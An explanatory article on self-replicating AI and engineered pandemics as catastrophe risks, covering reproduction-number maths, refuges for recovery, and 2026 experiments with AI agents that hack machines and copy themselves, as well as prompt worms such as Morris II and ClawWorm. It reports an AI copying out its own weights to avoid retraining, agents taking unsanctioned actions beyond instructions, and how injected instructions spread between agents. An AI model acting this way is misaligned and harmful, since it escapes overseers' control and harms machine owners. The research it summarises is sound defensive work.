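# Self-replicating AI and engineered plagues as catastrophe scenarios, and refuges for recovery

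## What self-replicating threats and refuges are

A self-replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself that can do the same. Viruses and bacteria are familiar examples in biology. The best-known example among machines is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. Self-replicators are especially important in the study of global catastrophes (events that do severe damage across the world, whether or not humanity recovers) because a small release can grow large with no further effort from whoever began it. An engineered virus, or an AI program that installs itself on one machine after another, may do nearly all its harm through copies that nobody released. Some of the researchers who work on these dangers also propose refuges, which are isolated, well-supplied places where a group of people could survive a catastrophe and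 help rebuild afterwards.

### Copies that copy

The requirement that copies can themselves make copies excludes many copying processes, such as photocopying. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) gives the example of bus schedules, which planners often improve with a program that copies and alters candidate schedules and keeps the best. The program does the copying, so the schedules are not self-replicators. Hintze's own experiments used very small language models, each of which wrote a program that trained its successor. An offspring counted only if it could also reproduce. In one lineage, three successive generations of 20 offspring each included 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. The rest had errors, all of them fatal, because nearly any change to the program broke it.

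A self-replicator does not have to be self-sufficient. Hintze points out that a virus relies on the machinery of the cell it infects, and that people need a mate and food they cannot synthesise. So software can be a self-replicator even if it depends on computers, electricity and code it did not make. This dependence matters for defence because defenders might take away what a replicator needs.

To replicate, an AI mainly has to copy its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, to another machine. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools by a supporting program called a harness, so that it can take actions as well as answer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a working copy of its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines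 without human supervision. This definition doesn't require the copy to be able to replicate itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which reports tests for the research group Palisade, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) counted a working replica as a success and treated a replica that made another as a stricter test.

Whether an AI model can copy itself depends largely on who has its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those in the Qwen family. Other companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. In the Palisade tests, agents running on Claude and GPT models could not send their own weights anywhere, so they installed a Qwen model instead, which is strictly speaking replication of Qwen rather than self-replication.

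### Growth by copying

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with two numbers. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that each infection causes (for software, new copies per copy). R0 is the value of R in a population where everyone is still susceptible. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* defines the generation interval as the time between a person becoming infected and infecting someone else.

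If R stays the same from one generation to the next, the nth generation contains R0ⁿ cases on average. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* gives this formula for the start of a pandemic. Cases grow exponentially when R is above 1, because each generation is larger than the last by a constant factor, and the chain dies out when R is below 1, because each generation is smaller.

If R = 2 and a generation lasts five days, a single case leads to 2⁶ = 64 new cases in the sixth generation, at thirty days, and 2¹² = 4,096 in the twelfth, at sixty days. Counting everyone infected since the start, the totals are 127 and 8,191. Five days is realistic, since *COVID19-world*, a data application, uses an estimate of 4.7 days between the onset of symptoms in one COVID-19 patient and in the next. At the same pace, the new cases in the 33rd generation, after about five and a half months,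 would outnumber the world's population.

Epidemics never do that, because they run out of people to infect. *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers* corrects for this by setting R equal to R0 times the share of the population still susceptible. The table applies this formula to an imagined town of 10,000, assuming that people mix at random and nobody catches the disease twice.

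| Day | Generation | New cases, unlimited hosts | New cases, town of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 6 | 64 | 63 |
| 45 | 9 | 512 | 463 |
| 60 | 12 | 4,096 | 1,877 |
| 75 | 15 | 32,768 | 447 |

For the first month the two columns are almost identical. By day 60 slightly less than half the town is still susceptible, so R has fallen below 1 and the next generation of cases is the first to be smaller than the last. New cases drop below one around day 100, and roughly 1,300 people never catch the disease. Turchin, Green and Denkenberger note in *Artificial Multipandemic as the Most Plausible and Dangerous Global Catastrophic Risk* that a deadly pandemic also tends to kill the people who spread it most, which lowers R further.

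R alone does not determine how fast something spreads. If all generation intervals are equal, R0 = e^(rT), where r is the growth rate and T is the generation interval, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by r. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses this form for two mosquito-borne viruses. In the example above, the doubling time is five days. If R stays at 2 but the generation interval shortens to an hour, the first 60 days of growth take 12 hours. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) warn in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that R0 does not measure how severe a disease is, and that it is not a fixed biological property of the pathogen, because it also depends on how people live and meet.

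Exponential growth is also easy to miss early on. Turchin and colleagues consider a pandemic that doubles every month. It would take about 30 months to reach a billion people, and after 15 months it would have reached only about 33,000. Chance matters most at this stage too. Even when R is well above 1, the first case may happen to infect nobody, and the outbreak then ends before anyone notices it.

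### Software and organisms

Self-replicating software copies faster. Air and colleagues put each replication at 30 to 60 minutes, even though the largest model they copied filled about 119 gigabytes. This is a lower bound on the generation time because a replicator must also find its next host, and the agents in these tests already had each target's address. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

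Organisms have more available hosts than self-replicating AI does. A human pathogen can infect billions of people, who live on every inhabited continent and meet one another daily. An AI agent that carries its own weights needs a machine with enough graphics-processor memory to run them, and only a small fraction of the servers exposed to the internet have enough. A conventional worm is far smaller and can run on ordinary computers. The limit on AI agents may loosen, since the fraction of suitable servers is growing and capable models are shrinking. Quick copying does not guarantee an R above 1 for self-replicating AI, because an agent may not find enough suitable machines.

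Self-replicating AI also differs from organisms in that a copied weights file is exact, and Hintze argues that a lineage of exact copies cannot evolve. Organisms cannot eliminate copying errors, and selection acts on those errors. Influenza changes so quickly that several strains circulate at once. In some of Hintze's experiments, the models' weights served as their genome, and each model altered its offspring's weights. Twelve populations independently acquired a change that disabled the altering step. Models that copied themselves exactly then took over because none of their offspring were defective.

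This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI agent using the same weights can try a different approach on each machine. The agents that Air and colleagues studied set up their replicas in different ways. But exact copying should also help defenders, to the extent that the copies share weaknesses.

Patching a computer is roughly like immunising a person, and disconnecting it is roughly like isolating them. Turchin and colleagues compare widespread antivirus software to herd immunity, the state in which so many hosts are protected that an infection cannot keep spreading. A software update travels over the same networks as the worm and at the same speed, but people have to manufacture and inject a vaccine. Writing before COVID-19, Turchin and colleagues put the preparation time for a vaccine at more than a year. People who recover from an infection often keep some immunity, whereas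 a computer that is wiped and restarted without the patch is as vulnerable as before.

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. Air and colleagues stress that there is no single switch once copies of the weights run on machines in many hands. Defenders must then find and disable every copy. They can at least cut the power to a machine, but they have no comparable way to stop a pathogen, which stops spreading only when it runs out of people it can reach and infect.

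The most important difference between a pathogen and a computer worm may be that a pathogen harms people directly, whereas a worm has to damage something they cannot live without. Any scenario of mass death from software alone therefore needs an additional step. Turchin and colleagues observe that the owner of an infected computer is still alive. By their rough count, the number of computer viruses grew a thousandfold per decade, yet the internet kept working.

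### Mass death, collapse, existential catastrophe and recovery

Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths on at least two continents. The 1918 influenza, which killed about 1 per cent of the world's population, meets this threshold, but industrial society continued after it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes collapse as a large and lasting decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that keep global civilisation going, but gives no numerical threshold. A collapse may last for centuries and still be recoverable, and the recovered society need not resemble the present one.

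An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Jebari reports the argument, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, that killing all of humanity would be far worse than killing 99 per cent of it. If the species would otherwise last some 10 million years, about the average for a successful mammal, extinction would prevent trillions of future lives. On the view that only people who already exist matter, the difference is just the deaths of the remaining 1 per cent. Jebari calls that a minority view, but the case for spending heavily on refuges depends on rejecting or at least doubting it.

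None of these outcomes follows automatically from another. Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of an existential outcome that passes through a catastrophe as p × (1 − Q), where p is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent loss once it has happened. In an invented example where p is 1 in 100 and Q is 0.9, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Raising Q to 0.95 halves that risk without changing the chance of the catastrophe. Patches and vaccines mostly lower p, while refuges are meant to raise Q. Refuges do nothing about the other route Sienicki and Sienicki identify, in which people gradually and permanently lose control of their future without a catastrophe.

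### What a refuge must do

Distinguishing shelters from refuges is useful, although the EA Forum's online reference entry *Refuges* treats "refuge", "bunker" and "shelter" as synonyms. A shelter protects its occupants from a hazard, whether or not it is also meant to aid recovery afterward. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) uses "refuge" to mean a place designed both to survive a global catastrophe and to aid the recovery. Switzerland's communal bunkers, which Beckstead describes as holding four and a half months of food, are shelters in this sense.

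The qualities that Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, look for in a refuge fall under three tasks:

- **Keep the hazard out.** Against a pathogen this means that no case ever gets inside, since one is enough to start the multiplication. Jebari objects to shelters that people enter only when the alarm sounds, because one of them may carry a microbe that lies dormant for a long time. Hence the proposal that a crew should live in the refuge continuously.
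- **Sustain the occupants.** They need food from a stockpile, from plants or from chemical synthesis, and an underground refuge must also shed the heat it produces. Baum and colleagues include pleasantness among the requirements, sensibly enough, as a refuge that its crew abandons has failed.
- **Let them rebuild.** This takes enough people to found a new population, along with things such as seeds, tools and libraries.

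The requirements conflict. Secrecy would protect the occupants from desperate outsiders but also keep out latecomers whom the refuge could have saved. A refuge may not need to be remote to be isolated. The Society for Risk Analysis's *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study that counts China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19.

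Beckstead treats building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not. The bet fails if the disaster is too small, because enough people outside will survive to rebuild. It also fails if the disaster reaches into the refuge. Beckstead puts runaway AI in this second group, reasoning that a powerful hostile force could probably destroy any survivors. A worm that only breaks things is different because it does not target people.

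### How researchers use an imagined catastrophe

Many of these scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, and they are mainly useful for working out which steps a disaster would require. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one such sequence for AI, in which a hazardous process has real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a catastrophe follows, and then preservation and recovery fail as well. Each step requires its own evidence. For example, a laboratory demonstration that an agent can copy itself does not show whether R would exceed 1 among defended machines, or whether anyone would die if it did. Preventing any necessary step blocks that route to disaster, though there may be others.

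Beckstead likewise takes a list of proposed catastrophes and asks how a refuge would help if each one happened, without judging how likely it is. Forecasting is a separate task and easy to get wrong. Turchin and colleagues extrapolated from the history of computer viruses that many artificial pandemics could be under way at once as early as 2025. They cautioned against treating this as a prediction, and no artificial pandemic occurred that year.

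The method can test only the steps that somebody has thought of. This limitation is Jebari's main argument for refuges. Engineers add safety barriers to a reactor because they expect it to fail in ways they have not foreseen, and a sealed, self-sufficient community might likewise protect against disasters that nobody has listed. Beckstead goes through the listed scenarios and finds few in which a refuge would decide the outcome. The two therefore disagree partly about refuges and partly about whether the known scenarios are a fair sample of what could go wrong.

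## AI programs that copy themselves across a network

In 2026 two research groups built AI agents that broke into a computer, set up a working copy of themselves on it, and then did the same from the new machine. Both groups used test machines they had made easy to break into. Palisade's agents copied a complete language model to each new machine. A team based mainly at the University of Toronto built a worm that could also spread to machines too small to run a model.

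These experiments measure whether an agent can replicate when told to, not whether it would try without an instruction. A model could have either the ability or the inclination without the other. If a criminal releases a worm on purpose, the agent's inclination hardly matters, because the criminal supplies the instruction. But an agent that escapes on its own initiative would have to be both able and inclined to replicate.

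### Tests of the component skills

Earlier researchers mostly tested parts of the process. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) presented their results as a challenge to OpenAI and Google DeepMind's judgement that their own models posed minimal risk of self-replication. Air and colleagues report that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) succeeded in 70 per cent of Pan, Dai and colleagues' trials. But the agent already had access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in.

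*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests four abilities that an agent would need in order to replicate across the internet: getting hold of model weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping those machines while staying out of human control. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. On 15 of the families, the best model of the time had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did this well in only 9 families. Models were good at renting computing power through a provider's website, but they never fooled the kind of identity check that banks use.

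Scores then rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI still thought replication was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real replicator would have to complete several of them in sequence undetected. For example, if replication took four steps, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, an attempt would succeed about 13 per cent of the time.

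AISI's blog had announced no newer RepliBench scores as of 26 October 2026, but models have kept improving at hacking, the most closely related skill. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models were well above that trend.

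RepliBench is better at ruling replication out than at showing it is possible. AISI reasons that a model that cannot do all of the tasks probably cannot replicate. But which tasks are necessary depends on the route. An agent that takes over other people's computers doesn't need a bank account, so the identity check that stopped the 2025 models would not have blocked it. Both 2026 experiments used this route.

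Developers have given replication less weight in their own safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously, but the 2026 version dropped that threshold. OpenAI has moved replication into a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release.

### The Palisade experiments

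Most runs in the Palisade study took place on a closed network with two simulated machines. One held the agent and the model files, and the other ran a web application with a single security flaw. Air and colleagues prompted the agent to break into the second machine and install a full working copy of the model and its harness there. The prompt named the target but didn't describe the flaw, and the agent got no further help. The researchers recorded progress at eight points, four in the break-in and four in the copying, and counted a replica as working if it answered requests.

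The table gives the results against the first target. The success rates leave out the runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
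| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring ability, but it changes some of the results a lot. Across all runs, including refusals, GPT-5.4 produced a replica in only 15 per cent, and the largest Qwen model in 7 per cent. The samples are also small. Twelve successes in 36 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 20 and 50 per cent, so the tie between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B is weak evidence that they are equally able. The two models also worked under different conditions, because the open-weight models used different harnesses and handed the copying to a second agent.

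Most of the improvement in self-replication from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 was in what amounts to system administration, rather than in hacking. The targets were easy, and Opus 4, a model from May 2025, gained full control of them in all 36 of its runs. But it usually failed to move a very large file and get the model running at the other end. It finished the transfer in 8 runs and had a working replica in 2. Opus 4.5 gained full control in all 37 runs that it did not refuse. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs and had a working replica in 29.

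The Claude and GPT agents could not reach their own weights, so they had to copy a Qwen model instead. Air and colleagues included these agents to estimate what open-weight models will manage once they catch up. The 81 per cent is therefore the rate at which Opus 4.6 can plant a Qwen model on a weak machine. The planted copy would have to carry on with Qwen's abilities, and that Qwen model succeeded 19 per cent of the time against the same target.

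Palisade also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. Copies of the largest Qwen model succeeded in 9 per cent of the runs they did not refuse against a second round of targets, and 6 per cent against a third. The targets in each round had different flaws, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the copies were getting worse. In a separate demonstration, Palisade rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Qwen3.6-27B started on the first with a single prompt and had reached the other three when the researchers stopped it after 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a step. The researchers had arranged for each machine to find the next under the same name, so the agent never had to search for a target. One completed chain is not enough to estimate how often the agent would succeed. If each step succeeded a third of the time, for example, a chain of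 three steps would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

Palisade's public simulator uses the measured success rates and copying times to project how quickly the copies would multiply. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* (2026), it assumes that every copy keeps copying and that targets never run out. Under these assumptions, an Opus agent produces 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, or one doubling every 53 minutes. Palisade describes this as an upper limit, since real machines have better defences and an agent would have to find suitable ones by itself. The Opus figure also assumes that every copy succeeds as often as Opus does, but the copies Opus made in the experiments were Qwen models.

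The reproduction number, R, depends on how many machines each copy can attack as well as on its success rate. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts and can attack k suitable machines before someone shuts it down, R is roughly p × k. With p at 33 per cent, R exceeds 1 if each copy can attack more than three suitable machines. With p at 6 per cent, each copy must be able to attack at least 17. Palisade measured p on easy targets, but its experiments provide no information about k on the open internet, so they can't be used to estimate R there.

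### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a worm on a test network that imitated a company's. Unlike a prompt worm, which spreads as text that AI agents pass to one another, this worm takes over whole machines. The network had 33 virtual machines, including small internet-connected devices, that ran various versions of Linux and Windows. Each had at least one weakness of a kind that real attackers exploit. For its reasoning, the worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The team started one copy on one machine, let it run for seven days without intervening, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

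In an average run, the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. The copying continued for about five generations on average and seven at most. Guan and colleagues write that the worm took control of 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. Their figure is apparently a share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified, since 23.1 out of 31.3 is 73.8 per cent. The 61.8 per cent they give for copying is a share of all 33 machines.

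Individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded 44 per cent of the time. In most failures, the model's approach was sensible but its code contained mistakes. The worm spread as far as it did because, when one copy failed on a difficult machine, other copies tried again, each with a fresh line of reasoning, until an attempt worked.

Once the worm controlled a machine, it installed a copy 88 per cent of the time. The model had made frequent errors at this stage without help, so the team gave it purpose-built installation tools. The Palisade agents had only general-purpose harnesses, and several of them broke in easily but then failed to install a copy. The comparison is rough because the two studies also copied different things, but it suggests that a good harness can make up for a fairly weak model. Guan and colleagues argue that harness design is now the limiting factor.

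An ordinary worm, such as WannaCry or NotPetya in 2017, exploits a fixed list of flaws, so defenders can stop it by patching them. The Toronto worm examines each machine and then works out how to attack it, so patching one flaw may leave other ways in. The team's test included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Using public advisories, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Defenders may therefore have only days between the announcement of a flaw and an attack that uses it.

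Several times, the worm rewrote parts of its own code after a failed attempt. Such changes could make copies differ even when they all use the same weights. The team put its containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it, and checked each machine directly because it could not trust the worm's logs.

### Running without an AI company

Many protections against misuse assume that the model runs on its developer's servers. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, limit the number of requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. But the developer can't limit, monitor or cut off a worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines, because the worm has no account and sends the developer no requests. The owners of those machines pay for the processors and electricity, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing. Training the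 model to refuse also offers little protection, since AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals from an open-weight model. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls at AI companies would not stop such a worm.

Keeping the most capable models closed would delay the spread of their hacking abilities for a while. In a comparison listed on its blog, AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

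The Toronto worm is designed to divide the work among its copies. A copy installs the language model if its machine has a suitable graphics processor. Otherwise, it sends its prompts to a copy that has the model, and switches to another if that one stops responding. This lets the worm spread to small devices that cannot run a language model themselves.

In the main experiments, however, the captured machines did not run the model. The team had 30 graphics processors and wanted to test several networks in parallel, so all the copies drew on a shared pool. The team separately tested installing the model on machines with their own processors, and the full installation worked in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the worm might have spread more slowly if it had needed to acquire its own processors as it went.

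Because the worm doesn't rely on AI companies, it also depends on captured machines to run its model. Five of the 33 machines in the test network counted as having graphics processors. Guan and colleagues stress that no single machine is essential, which is true as long as at least one machine with the model survives. If defenders disconnected every machine with the model, the copies on small devices would have no model to direct them unless they could reach one elsewhere.

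### How fast the worm spread

The average run went from one copy to 21.4 in seven days, including the original. That is log₂ 21.4 ≈ 4.4 doublings, or one every 1.6 days. At that rate, one copy would become about 440,000 in 30 days.

That extrapolation is unsound because the growth was not exponential. Guan and colleagues describe it as linear at first and slower later. The worm reached half the network in about five days, or roughly 3.3 machines a day. At that pace it would have had about 100 copies after 30 days. The 1.6-day doubling time is an average over a week in which each doubling took longer than the last. At 3.3 machines a day, it takes about seven hours to go from one copy to two, but more than two days to go from 8 to 16.

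Growth slowed towards the end because few machines were left and those were the hardest to take over. It is less clear why growth was linear at the start, when exponential growth might be expected. Each target required hundreds of calls to the model, so copies sharing a fixed pool of processors may have slowed each other down. The copies also reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine, and in a network of 33, few unreserved machines soon remained. A larger network would ease the shortage of targets but might worsen the shortage of processors, so the laboratory curve is a poor guide to how either shortage would affect growth there.

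The Toronto worm was slow compared with conventional worms, which can replay a fixed attack as fast as the network allows. Guan and colleagues point out that this gives defenders more time, although they expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten that time.

### From test networks to the internet

The most obvious objection is that both teams built their targets to be vulnerable. Each of Palisade's machines had one simple flaw and no firewall, limit on repeated requests or intrusion detection. Getting from the web application to control of the whole machine was also much easier than usual. In the Toronto network every machine had a weakness, none had antivirus software, and each could connect to all the others, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Companies can reduce the number of machines that a copy can reach by dividing their networks into sections and checking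 every request for access.

This objection seems right about the numbers, since the success rates of 81 and 44 per cent apply to machines known to have a usable weakness. The objection is weaker against the claim that such a worm is possible, because the weaknesses in the Toronto network came from official lists of what attackers exploit, and most real attacks use known flaws and poor configuration. It is still unclear how common vulnerable machines are on a real network, and whether a worm would find enough of them before someone noticed it.

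Suitable hardware is even scarcer, though how scarce depends on the model. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade study needs two data-centre processors, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The two smaller models that replicated need only one, at $1 to $2 an hour. They are also small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards, according to a threshold set by the research group Epoch AI.

In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether small models could spread among much cheaper hosts, namely poorly secured consumer devices such as television boxes and smart ovens, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026) in The Straits Times. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security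 steps removed. One 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, according to *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* (2026) in the Financial Express.

Anthropic said that no fully autonomous replicator existed yet, but that small models could become capable of replication by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Geo News that the post was an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (*Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). The tests weaken the argument that a replicator must find data-centre hardware, but they don't show that a model small enough to run on a television box could also break into the next device without help. Anthropic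 expects such replicators to spread slowly.

A third difficulty for a replicator is avoiding notice. Copying a model means moving a very large file, and a machine that suddenly starts running a language model shows unusual processor use. The Toronto worm also left consistent traces on the network, but the researchers had deliberately given it no means of hiding, and they warn that an attacker might add one. Air and colleagues add that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, and that their agents had no fixed way of moving the files. Some agents downloaded the Qwen weights from the public repository Hugging Face, without any prompting, instead of copying them from the first machine.

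Detection has to be quick to be useful. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before an organisation notices an intrusion, and the Toronto worm took over most of its network in seven days. The comparison probably overstates the worm's advantage a little, since the ten-day figure comes from real intruders, many of whom hide. That figure also reflects current practice, and defenders who knew what to look for could automate much of the response. Nobody tried to stop the agents in either experiment, so the results don't show how many copies would survive an active defence, let alone whether a population of rogue AIs could keep growing for months.

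### Whether an agent would try

All of these agents replicated because someone had set them up to do it. Each of the 22 versions of Palisade's prompt instructed the agent to replicate. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) similarly cautions that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not mean that a model would attempt replication spontaneously. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, although measured ability had risen steeply.

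In other experiments, models have tried to copy themselves when given a reason to. Air and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and were under operational pressure. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out what it took to be its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in a control condition. These results show that a model's inclination to copy itself depends heavily on circumstances, but they provide little evidence of how often such circumstances arise in ordinary use.

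An agent might copy itself without any settled wish to survive, simply because copying is useful for a task. Air and colleagues think this becomes more likely as developers train models to pursue longer-term goals, since an agent with more machines and less risk of interruption has a better chance of finishing. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which agents went well beyond their instructions in pursuit of a task, taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Such action is different from replication, but it suggests that instructions don't reliably limit what an agent does.

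The agents needed an instruction to replicate, but that hardly matters for deliberate misuse, since an attacker would give one. The experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026) were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about agents getting out of control. Air and colleagues consider such use plausible soon, even by attackers with few resources, because the Qwen models that replicated and the harnesses they ran in are free to download.

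## Messages that spread from one AI agent to another

A prompt worm is text that makes an AI agent act on it and pass it on to other agents. Unlike the Toronto worm of Guan and colleagues, it doesn't have to break into a computer, because it can use permissions the agent's owner has granted.

### How an agent becomes a carrier

A language model receives everything as one stream of text, including its owner's instructions, the files that describe its job, and any emails, web pages or chat messages it reads. Nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from material to work on. An outsider can therefore put instructions in an email and the model may follow them, which security researchers call prompt injection. An agent that can send messages may copy the instructions into them, and the next agent to read them may follow the instructions and pass them on too.

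An infection can persist in an agent's memory. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent saves an outsider's text to a file, later reads the file back as part of its own notes or instructions, and then does something risky, such as sending a message. Zha and Wang argue that for agents, reading a file can be more dangerous than writing to it, because whatever the model reads can change what it does next. Security engineers usually worry most about who can write to a file.

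Agents built on the same model tend to react to a text in similar ways, so a text that works on one will probably work on many others. Agents that run in the same harness also share any weakness in how it handles files and messages. But the company that runs a shared model can change it for every agent built on it at once.

### Morris II

The first demonstration dates from March 2024. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, named their worm Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988. In their abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, they called it the first worm designed to target networks of generative AI applications.

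The researchers targeted email assistants they had built themselves, mostly running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each assistant kept its user's emails in a database. To write a new email, it retrieved the most relevant old ones and gave them to the model as background. The researchers filled the databases with 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed US energy company, and added an infected email to each database. The infected text was meant to make the model ignore its usual rules, copy the text into the new email, and add private information from the user's other emails.

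Cohen and colleagues multiplied the success rates for retrieving the infected email, copying the text exactly and leaking at least one private item. With 20 emails retrieved at a time, the combined rate was about 20 per cent when the assistant was answering an email or expanding a draft. At that rate, an infected assistant would infect about one new assistant for every five emails it sent, if every recipient used a vulnerable assistant. If only one recipient in ten did, it would take about 50 emails.

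In simulated chains of 20 users, copying and leaking worked more than 90 per cent of the time up to the 11th user, and 40 to 80 per cent of the time by the 20th. But the researchers gave the model the infected email at every step, skipping the retrieval stage, where most failures seem to have occurred. The chains therefore show that the text survives repeated copying, but not that it would reach a 20th user unaided.

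Cohen and colleagues call the worm "zero-click" because the recipient needn't open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the assistant must still store, retrieve and process the email automatically, and that the experiment showed the attack was feasible but did not record an outbreak on public email systems. In the scenario, the user also sends the draft even though it contains the copied instructions. If the assistant sent emails without review, the user would have no chance to catch those instructions.

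### ClawWorm

By 2026, many people were running agents with much more freedom than an email assistant. OpenClaw is a free harness that lets a language model work continuously on its owner's computer, run commands and use more than 50 messaging services. It had over 40,000 active installations in April 2026. OpenClaw keeps each agent's personality, working rules and memories in ordinary text files, which it loads at the start of every session.

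In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a worm to attack unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a closed test network. They called the worm ClawWorm in the paper's first version, in March 2026. The worm is a set of instructions that the victim agent writes into its own rules file. The agent then performs some action every time it starts up, and passes the worm to other agents it talks to. It can do this by sharing a link to a web page, recommending an infected add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or posting the instructions in a chat.

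The researchers ran 2,250 trials on five models, with up to three attempts per trial. A trial succeeded if the agent saved the instructions, carried out the action after a restart, and later passed the worm on in a reply to a routine message. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Web link | Add-on | Chat text | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
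| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The worm succeeded about twice as often on MiniMax as on Kimi, so a population of agents that all ran on MiniMax would be unusually easy to infect. But mixing models would not be enough protection, because the add-on route worked more than half the time on every model tested. Repeated attempts also raised the worm's success rate, which on DeepSeek rose from 54 per cent of trials after the first attempt to 78 per cent after all three.

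These trials did not require a second agent to become infected. Zhang and colleagues tested spread between agents separately with 90 chains of up to five hops, apparently using MiniMax, the most easily infected model. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through add-ons, 4.1 through web links and 3.0 through chat text. Chat text did worst because each model reworded it slightly, and firm orders softened into suggestions. In all of a further 90 trials, the instructions were still in the agent's file after five restarts.

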